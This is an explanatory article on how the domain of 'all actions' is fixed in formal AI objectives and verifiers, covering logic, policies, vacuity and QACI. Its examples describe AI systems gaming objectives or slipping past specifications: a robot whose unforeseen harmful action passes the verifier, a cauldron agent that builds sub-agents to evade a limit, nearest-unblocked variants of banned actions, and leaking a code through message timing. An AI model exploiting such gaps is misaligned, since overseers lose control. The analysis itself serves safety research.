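# Making "all actions" precise in formal AI objectives and verifiers

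## What a quantifier is and what it ranges over

A formal specification is a mathematical statement of what an AI system must or must not do. A formal objective is a rule that scores the system's behaviour so that the system can search for high-scoring behaviour. Both often refer to all of the system's actions, outputs or plans. For example, an engineer may require that no action of a robot arm carries it outside its cage, or design a program to take the highest-scoring of all the actions available to it. Before a verifier (a procedure that checks whether a system, or one of its outputs, meets a specification) can test such a requirement, someone has to decide what "all" covers.

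Logicians do this with quantifiers and domains. A quantifier is an expression such as "for all" (∀) or "there is" (∃) that indicates how many things satisfy a condition. In logical notation the sentence "every shop on the street sells bread" becomes

∀x (Shop(x) → Bread(x)),

which reads: for any x, if x is a shop on the street, then x sells bread. The letter x is a variable, a placeholder, and the domain is the collection of things it may stand for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantifiers and Quantification* (2014), the modern treatment began with Gottlob Frege in 1879, and Frege and Bertrand Russell turned "every A is B" into a claim about everything: each thing is B if it is A. The paraphrase does not work for "most". "Most actions are safe" cannot mean that most things are safe if they are actions, since that would hold merely because most things are not actions.

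A formula of this kind has a truth value only in a model, which consists of a non-empty set D, the domain, and an interpretation that fixes which members of D each predicate applies to. The formula ∀x φ(x) is true in a model if φ holds for every member of D, so its truth value can depend on D. For example, "no number squared equals 2" is true of the natural numbers but false of the real numbers. A bounded quantifier has its domain written into the formula, so a reader who thinks the domain is wrong can see where to object. If S is the set of shops on the street, ∀x ∈ S Bread(x) has the same meaning as the longer formula above.

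### Constraint and maximum

"All actions" does two different jobs in work on AI. One is to impose a constraint:

∀a ∈ A (Does(a) → Safe(a)).

For every action a in the set A, if the system does a, then a is safe. The set may contain any number of dangerous actions, provided the system does none of them. The other job is to define a maximum. Let U be a utility function, which gives each action a number. An action a* in A is best if

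∀a ∈ A U(a) ≤ U(a*),

that is, if no action in A scores higher. Here the actions that the system leaves undone matter as much as the one it takes, because a* has to match or beat each of them. A single counterexample refutes either claim: an unsafe action that the system does, or an action that outscores a*. And both are relative to A. An action outside the set can neither violate the constraint nor dislodge a*, whatever it would do in the world.

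### Outputs, actions, plans and policies

The members of A can be of several kinds, and their number depends heavily on which kind is chosen. Suppose a robot accepts four commands (north, south, east, west) and runs for three steps. After each of the first two steps, a sensor returns one bit indicating whether the path is clear or blocked.

An output is a signal that the system sends through an interface its designers have described. The robot has four possible outputs at each step. An action is whatever the specification treats as one choice by the system. The natural option is to count each command as an action, which gives A four members, but a specifier could equally count a run of three commands as one action. The specifier also has to decide whether physical side effects, such as motor heat, count as actions.

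A plan is a sequence of actions fixed in advance. With four actions to choose from at each of three steps, the robot has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 plans. A policy, or strategy, is a rule that gives an action for every history of observations. There is one possible history before the first step, when the robot has observed nothing, two before the second and four before the third, which makes seven in all. A policy picks one of the four actions for each history, so there are 4⁷ = 16,384 policies. Only 64 of these ignore the sensor, and they are equivalent to the 64 plans.

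*Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007) gives the same count as a tree, with an action at each node and an observation on each branch. With three levels and two observations, the tree has seven nodes. The number of policies grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps. A fourth step would raise the number of plans for the robot from 64 to 256 and the number of policies from 16,384 to 1,073,741,824.

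These figures also depend on whether a policy is defined to respond to the agent's past actions as well as its observations. If it is, the formula in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) gives the robot 1 + 8 + 64 = 73 histories and 4⁷³ policies, about 9 × 10⁴³. Nearly all of these differ only in what they prescribe after actions that the robot would never have taken under that policy. A deterministic agent can work out its past actions from its observations, so the 4⁷ rules already cover everything it could do. If policies can be random, there are infinitely many of them. In *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026), a policy maps each sequence of observations to a probability distribution over actions, and there are infinitely many distributions over four commands.

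Constraints and maxima use these sets differently. If safety depends only on which actions the robot took and which bits it saw, a verifier can show that all 16,384 policies are safe by checking the 4³ × 2² = 256 possible complete runs, because a policy is safe exactly when every run it can produce is safe. A maximum, however, compares policies. Kaelbling et al. (1998) state its domain explicitly. They let P be the finite set of all policy trees of t steps, and define the value of a situation as the highest value that any tree in P achieves there. They also found that most trees can usually be discarded early, because some other tree, or a combination of others, does at least as well everywhere.

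Plans without a last step raise difficulties of another kind. One can list all finite plans, the shortest first, but no list contains every infinite plan. Given any list, take the plan whose first action differs from the first action of plan 1, whose second action differs from the second action of plan 2, and so on; it differs from every plan on the list. A verifier that tries candidates one at a time therefore cannot cover the domain even in unlimited time. Since programs are finite texts and one can list them, there are also infinite plans that no program generates. (Such a plan is a function from step numbers to actions, and quantifying over functions takes one into second-order logic.)

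A maximum may also fail to exist. Suppose a plan that waits n steps and then presses a button scores 1 − 1/n, and waiting forever scores 0. Pressing the button later always scores higher, but never pressing it scores 0, so no plan is best. Researchers mostly respond by choosing a smaller domain. *Successor Feature Sets* (2021) uses policy trees of finite depth and treats infinite policies as a limit as the depth grows. In *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies*, Meuleau, Kim and colleagues (2013) note that an optimal policy may be infinitely large, and instead search for the best policy that fits a finite machine of a given size. This gives a maximum only over the set they chose, and a larger machine might do better.

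### What happens when the domain grows

Consider a kitchen robot whose utility is the number of plates in the drying rack. The figures are invented.

| Action | Plates in the rack | Breaks a plate? |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | no |
| Wash carefully | 5 | no |
| Wash quickly | 7 | no |
| Tip the cupboard into the rack | 30 | yes |

Let A be the three actions the programmer thought of, which are the first three, and let B be all four. Going from A to B changes "No action breaks a plate" from true to false and "Some action puts at least ten plates in the rack" from false to true. The highest score rises from 7 to 30, and the action that achieves it is now tipping out the cupboard. For any sets A and B with A contained in B, a universal claim true over B is also true over A, an existential claim true over A is also true over B, and the highest score in B is at least the highest score in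 A.

Logic alone doesn't determine whether the new maximum is good. If the fourth action had been "run the dishwasher", with 20 plates and no breakages, everyone would have welcomed it. *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia with extensive material on AI alignment, describes the bad case. A programmer surveys a set of policies Π_N, finds that π₁ scores highest on U, and approves of π₁ by her own standard V. The AI searches a different set Π_M, which contains π₁ and also some π₀ with a higher U and a much lower V. The entry's example is a 2009 talk in which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise its gain in compressing sensory data, expecting this to produce science and art. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the AI would score higher by building devices that encrypt highly regular data and then reveal the key, since each revealed key makes a long, random-looking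 stream compressible.

Removing the bad option may not help. In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky imagines an agent that has to fill a cauldron and floods the workplace. Its designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, so it builds other agents that do the flooding. He claims that maxima tend to lie at the extremes of whatever set remains. He offers this as a hypothesis supported by thought experiments, so it is less well established than the inequality between the two maxima, which holds for any utility function.

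### Claims about nothing

Suppose the kitchen robot searches B and tips out the cupboard, breaking the plates, while the specification still has A, the three foreseen actions, as its domain. The constraint ∀a ∈ A (Does(a) → Safe(a)) is true because the robot did none of the three, so no member of A is a counterexample. The verifier therefore reports success.

If A is empty, "every action in A is safe" and "every action in A is unsafe" are both true, because a counterexample to either would have to be a member of A. Logicians call such claims vacuously true. Classical logic requires D to be non-empty, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. W. V. Quine proposed in 1954 that a logic allowing an empty D should count every universal formula as true in that domain and every existential formula as false. Requiring D to be non-empty does not prevent vacuous truth for a bounded quantifier,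 because A can be empty even when D has members.

This happens in practice, usually because the conditions that define a domain contradict one another. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five collections of mathematical problems written for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Its tools produced 4,833 findings of several kinds, including vacuous theorems, and 398 of the findings came with mechanical proof of a fault. In one problem, a hypothesis required that no number below N be a period of a certain object, and Lean could trivially prove that hypothesis false. Nothing satisfied the hypotheses, so a prover could have "solved" the problem without doing any of the intended mathematics.

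*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes an automatic test for this. It replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the old proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other. The test was prompted by a formal statement about the zeros of Fresnel integrals that had passed as a faithful translation even though no sequence of numbers could meet its conditions. A more reliable remedy is to exhibit a member of the domain. *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), a machine-checked result in geometry, names vacuity as the most important failure that successful compilation cannot rule out. It suggests that formally constructing known examples of the spaces in question, which nobody has yet done, would rule out one source of vacuity.

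### The order of quantifiers

Many specifications contain more than one quantifier, and then their order matters. In matching pennies two players each lay down a coin, heads or tails up, and the second player wins if the coins match. Let M be the set {heads, tails}. Then

∀x ∈ M ∃y ∈ M Wins(y, x)

is true: for every move there is a reply that beats it, namely the same face. Exchange the quantifiers and the result,

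∃y ∈ M ∀x ∈ M Wins(y, x),

is false, because it requires one reply that beats every move. Heads loses to tails and tails loses to heads. A player who sees the other coin first can win every time with the policy "copy it", whereas a plan fixed beforehand wins against only one of the two moves.

The same mistake is easy to make about safeguards. "For every harmful action there is a countermeasure" is much weaker than "there is a countermeasure that stops every harmful action", and it is little use to an operator who learns too late which action the system has taken. The weaker claim also depends on two domains, since adding harmful actions can make it false and adding countermeasures can make it true. In the coin game, letting only the first player stand a coin on its edge makes it false that every move has a winning reply, and letting the second player do so too makes it true again.

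### Too small, too large, never fixed

If the domain is too small, as with the kitchen robot, the specification can be true and the proof correct while the system does something that neither covers.

A quantifier's domain can also be too large. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that a problem about all positive integers changes meaning if the formal version ranges over Lean's natural numbers, which include 0. One unwanted member can make a true theorem false. Similarly, a controller that would never do harm may fail a safety requirement that covers motor commands the hardware cannot issue, and maximizing over a set that includes such commands may select one of them.

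Sometimes nobody fixes the domain. A tester may take "all actions" to mean everything the system could do during development, while the customer takes it to mean everything the system can do after an upgrade. Arbital's entry uses the term "context disaster" for the case in which a system behaves well over the first set, but the action that maximizes its objective over the second set is harmful. The tester and the customer can agree that a sentence about "all actions" is true without agreeing on anything about the actions that are in only one of the sets.

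## Deciding what counts as an action

Someone who lends out a laptop and asks the borrower to "delete everything" before returning it means the borrower's own files, and probably not the operating system. Philosophers of language call this unstated limit on what "everything" covers quantifier domain restriction. Stanley and Szabó (2000), reprinted in Stanley's *Language in Context* (2007), use the example "Every bottle is empty." A person who says this may mean the bottles in the room or the ones she bought recently, but rarely every bottle in the universe. Her listener usually knows which bottles she means, but can't learn this from the words alone, because they are the same in each case.

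Stanley and Szabó hold that the limit is nevertheless part of what the sentence means. As they put it in *Reply To Bach And Neale* (2000), nouns always occur with a "domain index", which works like a hidden variable that takes its value from the context. (Others attach the variable to the word "every" instead.) Someone who obeys the instruction to delete everything then makes this true:

∀x (x ∈ D → Deleted(x)),

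where D is whatever set the context supplies.

Kent Bach denies that the sentence contains any such variable. In his view, the listener infers the limit from what the speaker could plausibly mean. Bach (1994), in *Conversational Impliciture*, gives the example "Everybody is coming", which a speaker may use to mean that everybody in her class is coming to her party. The sentence doesn't include the words "in my class", and taken strictly it makes a far stronger claim. In another of his examples, a mother tells her son, who is upset about a cut finger, "You're not going to die." She means that he won't die from the cut, not that he will live forever. On this account, "delete everything" strictly requires ∀x Deleted(x), and the borrower relies on common sense to do less.

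One piece of evidence is that the domain can shift in the middle of a sentence. A handout by the linguist Kai von Fintel (1999) includes the example "Everybody is asleep and is being monitored by a research assistant." The assistant is presumably awake, so the domain of "a research assistant" includes people whom the domain of "everybody" excludes. The domain can also depend on another quantifier. If a script keeps the newest file in each folder and deletes everything else, "everything else" covers different files for each folder. A formula then needs a function C from folders to sets: for every folder f, and for every x in C(f), the script deletes x. Such cases rule out a single domain for the whole sentence. Von Fintel doubts that shifts like the one in the first example settle the dispute, because the competing accounts probably assign the same meanings. He expects the decisive arguments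 to come from syntax.

Someone writing a formal specification does not have to choose between the two accounts, because an unstated limit causes problems on both. If the formula contains a free variable D, it has no truth value until someone assigns D a set. If it contains no D, it covers every object in the model, including the operating system. Stanley and Szabó distinguish the value a context-dependent expression has from what gives it that value, such as a gesture or the speaker's intention. A verifier has no access to gestures or intentions unless someone encodes them, so the specifier has to write the set into the formula. The shifting examples suggest doing this separately for each quantifier, since one declaration at the top of the document may be wrong for some of them.

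### Candidates for the domain

A kitchen robot has a text channel to its owner, an arm with six joints, and a computer with a network connection. Its specification requires all its actions to be safe. The easiest domain to write down for "all actions" is the set of messages on a declared interface. If the text channel carries at most 500 characters from a fixed alphabet, this set is finite and anyone can check whether a string belongs to it. A rule about the strings themselves, such as one that no message may contain the digits of the owner's door code, then covers messages that no designer imagined.

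A domain of message strings leaves out much of what the messages do. "The stove is off" is the same string whether the stove is off or on, so a rule against false or harmful messages needs a world model as well as a set of strings. The domain also leaves out timing, unless the specifier defines each action as a string paired with the time it is sent. Otherwise, the robot could reveal the door code through the lengths of the pauses between harmless messages, and no member of the domain would contain the code. Checks on every output channel have the same weakness, because they can cover only the channels someone has listed.

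Motor commands are nearly as easy to describe. If each of six joints takes a 16-bit number, there are 2⁹⁶, or about 7.9 × 10²⁸, possible commands at each step. That is too many to try one at a time, but the set is well defined. A rule over these commands can limit the force the arm applies. It can't distinguish a command that lifts a cup from the same command when it pushes a hand against the wall. It also doesn't cover movements that no command causes, such as the arm dropping when the power fails.

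The specifier could avoid these omissions by counting every physical effect of the hardware as an action, including motor heat, fan noise, the computer's power draw and radio waves from its wiring. This rule would cover everything the robot does to its surroundings, but the specifier would no longer have a list of what it covers or a way to generate one.

An electronics experiment shows how hard it would be to write such a list even for a small device. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search for circuits that would oscillate at 25 kHz. An evolutionary algorithm set the switches on a board with ten transistors, tested each circuit in hardware, and bred new candidates from the ones that scored well. Circuits that oscillate almost never arise by chance, so the score also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise. Half of the 20 runs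 produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency.

Some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They seemed to be amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, using the circuit board's metal tracks as an aerial. When a person brought a hand close to one of these circuits, its output voltage rose. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope measuring them as a path to ground, and stopped working when someone unplugged it. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Reloading them made them work again, whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order.

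The radio was an input that nobody had modelled, rather than an unlisted output through which the device acted. Conductors that pick up radio waves can generally emit them too, but Bird and Layzell did not test for that. The experiment matters for specifications because the search had a completely explicit domain, the possible switch settings, yet the designers lacked a correct account of what each setting would do in that laboratory. Because the order of switching also had an effect, two settings that looked identical on paper could behave differently. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because a simulation contains only the interactions between device and surroundings that its programmer put in. A proof about all actions in a world model is likewise limited to the interactions that the model includes.

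If doing nothing is not an action, a robot that watches a pan catch fire complies with any rule that all its actions must be safe. The specifier can add a null action, which the robot performs at each clock tick when it sends no command. Whether the null action is safe depends on the state of the kitchen, so the specifier must also define when waiting is a violation. Without a null action, a system that must choose the best action in A will choose a harmful one if every action in A is harmful.

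A rule about outputs does not cover internal computation either. The robot could plan how to burn down the house, or store such a plan in memory, without breaking the rule until it sent a command. A processor's individual steps form a definite set, but it is unclear what it would mean for a single addition to be unsafe. Counting these steps as actions could also lead to an infinite regress if the robot has to check each action before performing it, because each check is itself a computation that would need its own check. A specifier who wants to include computation therefore has to exempt some of it.

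A robot could also build another agent using only ordinary messages, by sending a program over the network and starting it on another machine. A rule of the form ∀a ∈ A (Does(a) → Safe(a)) covers those messages, but the predicate Does applies only to the robot, so the rule doesn't cover the new agent's actions unless Safe takes account of them. Yudkowsky's cauldron-filling agent, whose designers limited how much material it could move, got around the limit by building another agent. A ban on building agents needs a definition that separates agents from thermostats and backup scripts. The specifier could instead count everything the new agent does as an action of its builder, but then A has to include actions through interfaces that do not exist yet.

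### Where the system ends

Each of these choices presupposes a line between the system and its environment. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes a verifier that takes separate models of the system and the environment, along with a property to check. It returns yes or no, usually with a counterexample if the answer is no. In the established successes of formal verification, such as device drivers, engineers know exactly which signals pass between the system and its environment. They may not know what the environment will do, but they can prove that the property holds for any behavior within stated limits.

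Seshia and colleagues think it may be impossible even to list the variables of the environment for a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic. Allowing the environment to do anything at all does not help much, because the verifier then reports many failures that could never happen. They propose that designers look for assumptions about the environment that are enough to guarantee the property being verified, and that the car monitor these assumptions as it drives. If the assumptions hold, the car is guaranteed to keep its distance from every object. "Every object" is another quantifier, and in practice a car can check it only for objects its sensors register.

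Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant call an agent "embedded" when it is part of the world it acts on. They contrast this with a person playing a video game, who is outside the game and affects it only through the buttons. Much of the mathematics of decision-making assumes an agent like the player, with a fixed set of actions and a fixed set of observations. A kitchen robot is embedded because its computer is one of the objects in the kitchen. Steam can damage its memory, and it can open its own case with its arm. A physical description of the kitchen doesn't specify which events are the robot's actions.

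An embedded agent also makes "if" hard to interpret. A deterministic program in a given situation does exactly one thing. Suppose it does not open the window. Under the ordinary logical reading of "if", any conditional with a false condition is true, so "if it opens the window, the house burns down" and "if it opens the window, the house does not burn down" are both true. Comparing the consequences of the members of A requires a reading on which these two statements can't both be true, and researchers have not agreed on one for programs that can reason about their own code.

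Garrabrant's Cartesian frames are a way of stating where someone has drawn the boundary. A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that assigns a world a·e in W to each pair. Let S be a set of worlds, for instance those in which the kitchen window is open. The agent can ensure S if

∃a ∈ A ∀e ∈ E (a·e ∈ S),

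so a single option must work against everything the environment might do. It can prevent S if some option keeps the world out of S whatever the environment does, and it controls S if it can do both.

The frame also defines what the agent can observe. Suppose the environment's options are rain and dry weather. A robot that can only open the window or shut it cannot respond to the weather. If we add the options "open it only when dry" and "open it only when raining", then for any two options, some option matches the first in the rain and the second in dry weather. In the theory, rain is observable when this condition holds.

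An agent therefore cannot both control and observe the same S, as long as E is not empty. Suppose a₀ ensures S and a₁ prevents it. If S were observable, the agent would have an option that gives the same result as a₁ whenever S holds and the same result as a₀ whenever it doesn't. If S holds under this option, a₁ produces the same outcome, so S does not hold. If S does not hold, a₀ produces the same outcome, so S holds, which is a contradiction in both cases.

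Moving the boundary between agent and environment changes what the agent can guarantee. If the arm's motors count as part of the robot, its options are movements, including keeping still, so it can ensure that the arm stays in its cage. If the motors count as part of the environment, E includes a fault that swings the arm while the computer is commanding it to stop. No option then ensures that the arm stays in its cage, although the machine and the set of possible worlds are the same. Cartesian frames can express this difference exactly, but they provide no reason to prefer either boundary. A proof that treats the motors as part of the robot does not protect against a motor fault.

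### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

Once the specifier has some idea of the actions, she can list the ones to forbid or the ones to permit. Let B contain everything the system could do, F the forbidden actions and P the permitted ones. The two rules are

∀a ∈ B (Does(a) → a ∉ F) and ∀a ∈ B (Does(a) → a ∈ P).

If she knew all of B, she could put every action outside P into F and the rules would be equivalent. They differ for actions she has not thought of, which are on neither list. A forbidden list lets the system perform them, and a permitted list does not.

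This difference matters when a system searches for high scores. Suppose the programmer of the earlier plate-stacking robot forbids it to tip out the cupboard, which scored 30. Pulling out a shelf so that its plates slide into the rack might score 28, and knocking them down with a broom might score 25. After a ban, the best remaining option is often a close variant of the banned action, because whatever made that action score well tends to make similar actions score well too. Yudkowsky calls this the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem.

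Let h be the highest score of any harmless action in B. If the system always takes the highest-scoring action still open to it, the forbidden list F prevents harm only if it contains every harmful action that scores above h. One omission is enough for harm, and harmful actions that tie with h are also a risk. The risk is lower if a banned action has no close variants, or if the system searches so few options that it may not find them. The programmer can also forbid an effect, such as breaking plates, instead of a method. This covers the shelf and the broom without naming them, but the robot then has to predict breakages, and any error in its world model becomes a gap in the ban.

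An omission from a permitted list makes the robot less useful. Suppose the programmer permits only doing nothing and washing by hand, which scores at most 7, when running the dishwasher would score 20 without breakages. The list then lowers the score by 13 plates. In general, the loss is the difference in score between the best harmless action in B and the best action in P. It tends to be largest in situations that nobody anticipated. A robot whose list does not include calling the fire brigade will not call it, and somebody must review the actions each new task requires before the robot can do it.

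This drawback pushes specifiers to permit broad categories, which can undo the protection. Permitting "run any command on the computer", for example, adds an enormous number of actions to P in a single entry. Harmless entries can also be dangerous in combination. Opening the gas tap and striking a match are both normal in a kitchen, but striking the match ten minutes after opening the tap can cause an explosion. A permitted list also works only where something blocks unlisted actions. Software can reject an unlisted command, and typed action sets can make one impossible to write, but neither can block physical effects such as the heat from a motor.

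A list of permitted actions is therefore the better choice when harm would be severe, the task is narrow, and commands pass through an interface that can refuse them. For a general assistant, such a list either blocks too many useful actions or grows until it includes actions that nobody has examined.

### The sets in one formal objective

Few proposals for an AI objective specify the set each variable ranges over. QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval), which Leake and Persson of the research group Orthogonal have written out as mathematics, comes close. They want a formula that scores an AI's possible actions in line with what people would want, without listing human values. The formula refers to a question stored on a computer and an answer that appears there later. It specifies what the answer would have been if the stored question had been different, such as a request for a good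 way to score actions. It then interprets that answer as mathematics and applies it to the actions.

| Variable | Set it ranges over |
|---|---|
| Initial state of the universe | A countable set of world-states, weighted by a distribution |
| Location of a stored string | Functions that take a replacement string and return the world-state that contains it |
| Information shared between locations | A countably infinite set, for instance all finite strings of bits |
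| Programs that extract and reinsert a string | Deterministic programs that always halt |
| Counterfactual question | Strings of bits exactly as long as the real question |
| Answer | A set of possible answer strings |
| Scoring function | Functions that give each action a score |
| Action | A finite set of strings of bits |

The AI also has two long strings of observations, which help to identify the world it is in. These are constants, so no quantifier ranges over them. In the simplest version the final score of an action a is a weighted average,

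U(a) = Σₕ w(h) sₕ(a),

where each hypothesis h combines an initial state of the universe with locations for the observations and the question, w(h) is its weight, and sₕ is the scoring function that the answer yields under that hypothesis. Nobody could compute this sum exactly, so the AI makes its best guess at a high-scoring action.

Because the set of actions is finite, it has a highest-scoring member as long as it is nonempty and every action has a score. Tamsin Leake, in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, assumes only that the set is countable and suggests that the set of all finite strings would work. That set is infinite, so it might have no highest-scoring action, as in the earlier example where pressing the button scores higher the longer one waits. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* has the AI return an action from "the set of all possible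 actions", which leaves the domain unspecified unless that set is defined.

QACI treats an action as a message on a declared interface. The AI returns one string and halts, and people then run the string, for example as a Linux command. The formal set of actions is therefore small, but a single action can have very large effects. Leake expects that the command would almost certainly build and launch a better AI, and everything that second AI did would follow from the one action. The formula leaves out the machine's other physical effects. An AI maximising this score might damage the world through a hardware vulnerability while working out its answer, so the proposal relies on containment strict enough to make the output the machine's only usable influence on the world.

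QACI attaches a signature to each genuine answer so that the AI cannot substitute a forgery. Leake and Persson require the function that generates signatures to be too hard for the AI to compute "in any way", including through clever tricks. They suggest a function that needs a quantum computer, with the AI confined to classical ones, and say that they may later find a more formal way to check that the AI is not computing it. The formalisation does not yet define the set of ways that "any" covers, so the requirement is not precise enough to prove.

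## Quantifying over properties, plans and strategies

One of QACI's variables ranges over scoring functions. A policy is a function too, from histories of observations to actions. First-order logic has no variables for functions. Its quantifiers range over objects, so it can say that one named policy π is safe,

∀h Safe(h, π(h)),

where h ranges over histories, but it can't put a quantifier in front of π. Second-order logic adds variables for functions, properties and relations, and can say that every policy is safe:

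∀F ∀h Safe(h, F(h)).

Ordinary language does this too. George Boolos's example, "There are some critics who admire only each other", asserts that a certain group of critics exists and seems to need a quantifier over groups.

Sometimes a first-order formula will do. A proof that assumes nothing about π beyond its being a policy already covers all policies. And if one can judge each action separately, "some policy is safe at every history" comes to the same thing as

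∀h ∃a Safe(h, a),

because a function that picks a safe action for each history is a safe policy. (With infinitely many histories, the existence of this function is a form of the axiom of choice.) This no longer works when safety depends on the whole run, as with the gas tap and the match. The formula then has to refer to the policy.

The other way to stay within first-order logic is to code policies as objects. The three-step robot had 16,384 policies, so a designer can number them and write Apply(p, h) for the action that policy number p gives at history h. Programs can also serve as codes, but for a robot that runs forever, most policies have no program, just as some infinite plans have none. Leaving those policies out may be acceptable for the robot, whose controller is a program anyway, but it is harder to justify for the weather or a human opponent.

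### Full and Henkin semantics

A formula that begins "for all properties X" doesn't specify which properties there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* describes two ways to specify them, both of which identify a property with the set of things that have it. Under full semantics, X ranges over every subset of the domain D, and a function variable ranges over every function on D. Under Henkin semantics, each model specifies the collections of subsets and functions that the quantifiers range over.

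A Henkin model may not supply just any collection. It has to satisfy the comprehension axioms, one for each formula φ:

∃X ∀x (X(x) ↔ φ(x)).

These guarantee that the collection contains every set that a formula can define. Because the formula may mention particular members of D, the two semantics agree on finite domains. If D is {a, b, c}, the formula "x = a or x = c" defines {a, c}, and similar formulas define the other seven subsets, so every Henkin model on this domain has all eight. An infinite domain has too few formulas to define every subset. If D is the set of natural numbers, the definitions can be listed, but no list contains every subset of D, by the same diagonal argument used earlier for infinite plans.

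Full models are the Henkin models that leave out no properties or relations. A sentence true in every Henkin model is therefore true in every full model, but the converse does not always hold. Henkin semantics in effect treats second-order logic as first-order logic with several sorts of object, such as numbers and sets of numbers. The designer who wrote Apply(p, h) was already doing this by treating policies as a second sort of object.

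### Why first-order logic cannot say that every plan is finite

Suppose a designer wants to describe a robot whose plans may have any finite length. She treats plans as objects and writes len(p) for the number of steps in p. Let T be the set, possibly infinite, of first-order sentences she uses to describe plans and numbers. In her intended model, the plans are all the finite sequences of the commands north, south, east and west. She wants T to imply that every plan is finite, meaning that counting up from 0 eventually reaches its length.

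The compactness theorem shows that T can't imply this. According to the theorem, a set of first-order sentences has a model if every finite subset has one. Compactness follows from Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929, which implies that one can derive a contradiction from any set of first-order sentences that has no model. The derivation uses only finitely many of the sentences, so those sentences have no model either.

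The argument about plans then takes four steps.

1. Add a new name c, for a plan, and the sentences len(c) > 0, len(c) > 1, len(c) > 2 and so on, one for each numeral. Call the enlarged theory T⁺.
2. Take any finite part of T⁺. It contains only finitely many of the new sentences, so one of them has the largest numeral, say 57. Let c be the plan that goes north 58 times. The designer's intended model, with c understood in this way, satisfies every sentence in the finite part.
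3. Since every finite part of T⁺ has a model, compactness gives a model of the whole of T⁺.
4. In that model c is a plan whose length is greater than every numeral. But the model satisfies every sentence of T, so T does not imply that every plan is finite.

The argument works for any T that is true in the intended model, including the set of all first-order sentences true there, as long as plans have no maximum length. The sentence "Every plan has at most 1,000 steps" is easy to write in first-order logic, and adding len(c) > 1000 to it gives a finite theory with no model.

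A length like that of c is called nonstandard. Let L be the length of c. Yudkowsky's dialogue *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* describes the numbers around L. L has a predecessor L − 1, which has a predecessor L − 2, and none of these is an ordinary number, so L lies on a chain that runs without end in both directions. If the theory includes addition, L + L is larger than everything on that chain, so it must lie on another one. There are infinitely many such chains. The plan c has a first step and a last step, and every step but the last has a next one, but someone counting from the first step would never reach the last.

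Nonstandard lengths affect what a verifier can prove. Even if a controller never presses a certain button, however long it runs, first-order axioms may have a model in which it presses the button at a nonstandard step L. "The controller never presses the button" then can't be proved from the axioms, because it is false in one of their models. Yudkowsky makes the point with a Turing machine, an idealised computer, that halts only at a nonstandard time. One of his readers explains what halting at such a time means when a machine can only run for ordinary times. Logicians code a history of the machine as a single number. A nonstandard number can satisfy the formula for "codes a complete history that ends in halting" even though it codes no history that any machine could have.

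Nonstandard plans can leave a safe system without a proof of safety, and they can cause false alarms in a tool that searches for models in which something goes wrong. They cannot make an unsafe system provably safe, because whatever follows from true axioms holds in the intended model. They also cannot hide an action that the controller takes. If it presses the button at step 97, then every model contains step 97, and one can prove that it presses the button by following it for 97 steps.

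First-order theories also can't fix the number of plans when that number is infinite. The Löwenheim–Skolem theorems state that a first-order theory with a countable vocabulary and an infinite model has models of every infinite size. The four-command robot has uncountably many infinite plans, meaning that no list, even an infinite one, contains them all. But any such theory of these plans has a model with only countably many. Even if the theory proves that no list contains every plan, that theorem is true in the countable model, because the model doesn't include a list of all its plans.

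### One axiom or infinitely many

The natural remedy is the principle of induction, stated as a single second-order axiom:

∀X [(X(0) ∧ ∀n (X(n) → X(n+1))) → ∀n X(n)].

By the induction axiom, if a property holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number. Under full semantics, the sets that X ranges over include the set of numbers someone can reach by counting from 0. This set meets both conditions, so it contains every number. L is not in it, so L does not exist. Together with the axioms that 0 is not a successor and that different numbers have different successors, induction fixes the natural numbers up to isomorphism, meaning that the members of any two models can be paired off so that zero and successors match. The designer can now state that every plan is finite by requiring plan lengths to be numbers in this sense. Compactness then fails, because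 if T contains the induction axiom, every finite part of T⁺ still has a model but T⁺ has none.

First-order arithmetic has a schema instead, a template that gives one axiom for each formula φ:

(φ(0) ∧ ∀n (φ(n) → φ(n+1))) → ∀n φ(n).

The schema excludes many strange models. For example, it implies that no number equals itself plus 3, which rules out loops of three numbers. But it covers only sets that some formula defines, and in a nonstandard model no formula defines the set of ordinary numbers. If φ did define it, the axiom for φ would imply that every number in the model satisfies φ, including L. Under Henkin semantics, the single axiom can also miss this set, because a Henkin model can leave it out of its collection of sets.

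*Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* puts the difference in terms of someone who answers yes or no to each number. Suppose the answers are yes to 0, yes to the successor of every number that got a yes, and no to some number all the same. A believer in the schema thinks that no rule one could write down gives such answers. A believer in the axiom, fully interpreted, thinks that nobody could give them by any method, including at random. The axiom also applies without change if the designer later adds a predicate such as Overheated(n), whereas the schema needs new instances for formulas that contain it. (In a proof system, though, the comprehension axioms for the new predicate have to be added, so some of this advantage disappears.)

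### What full second-order logic costs

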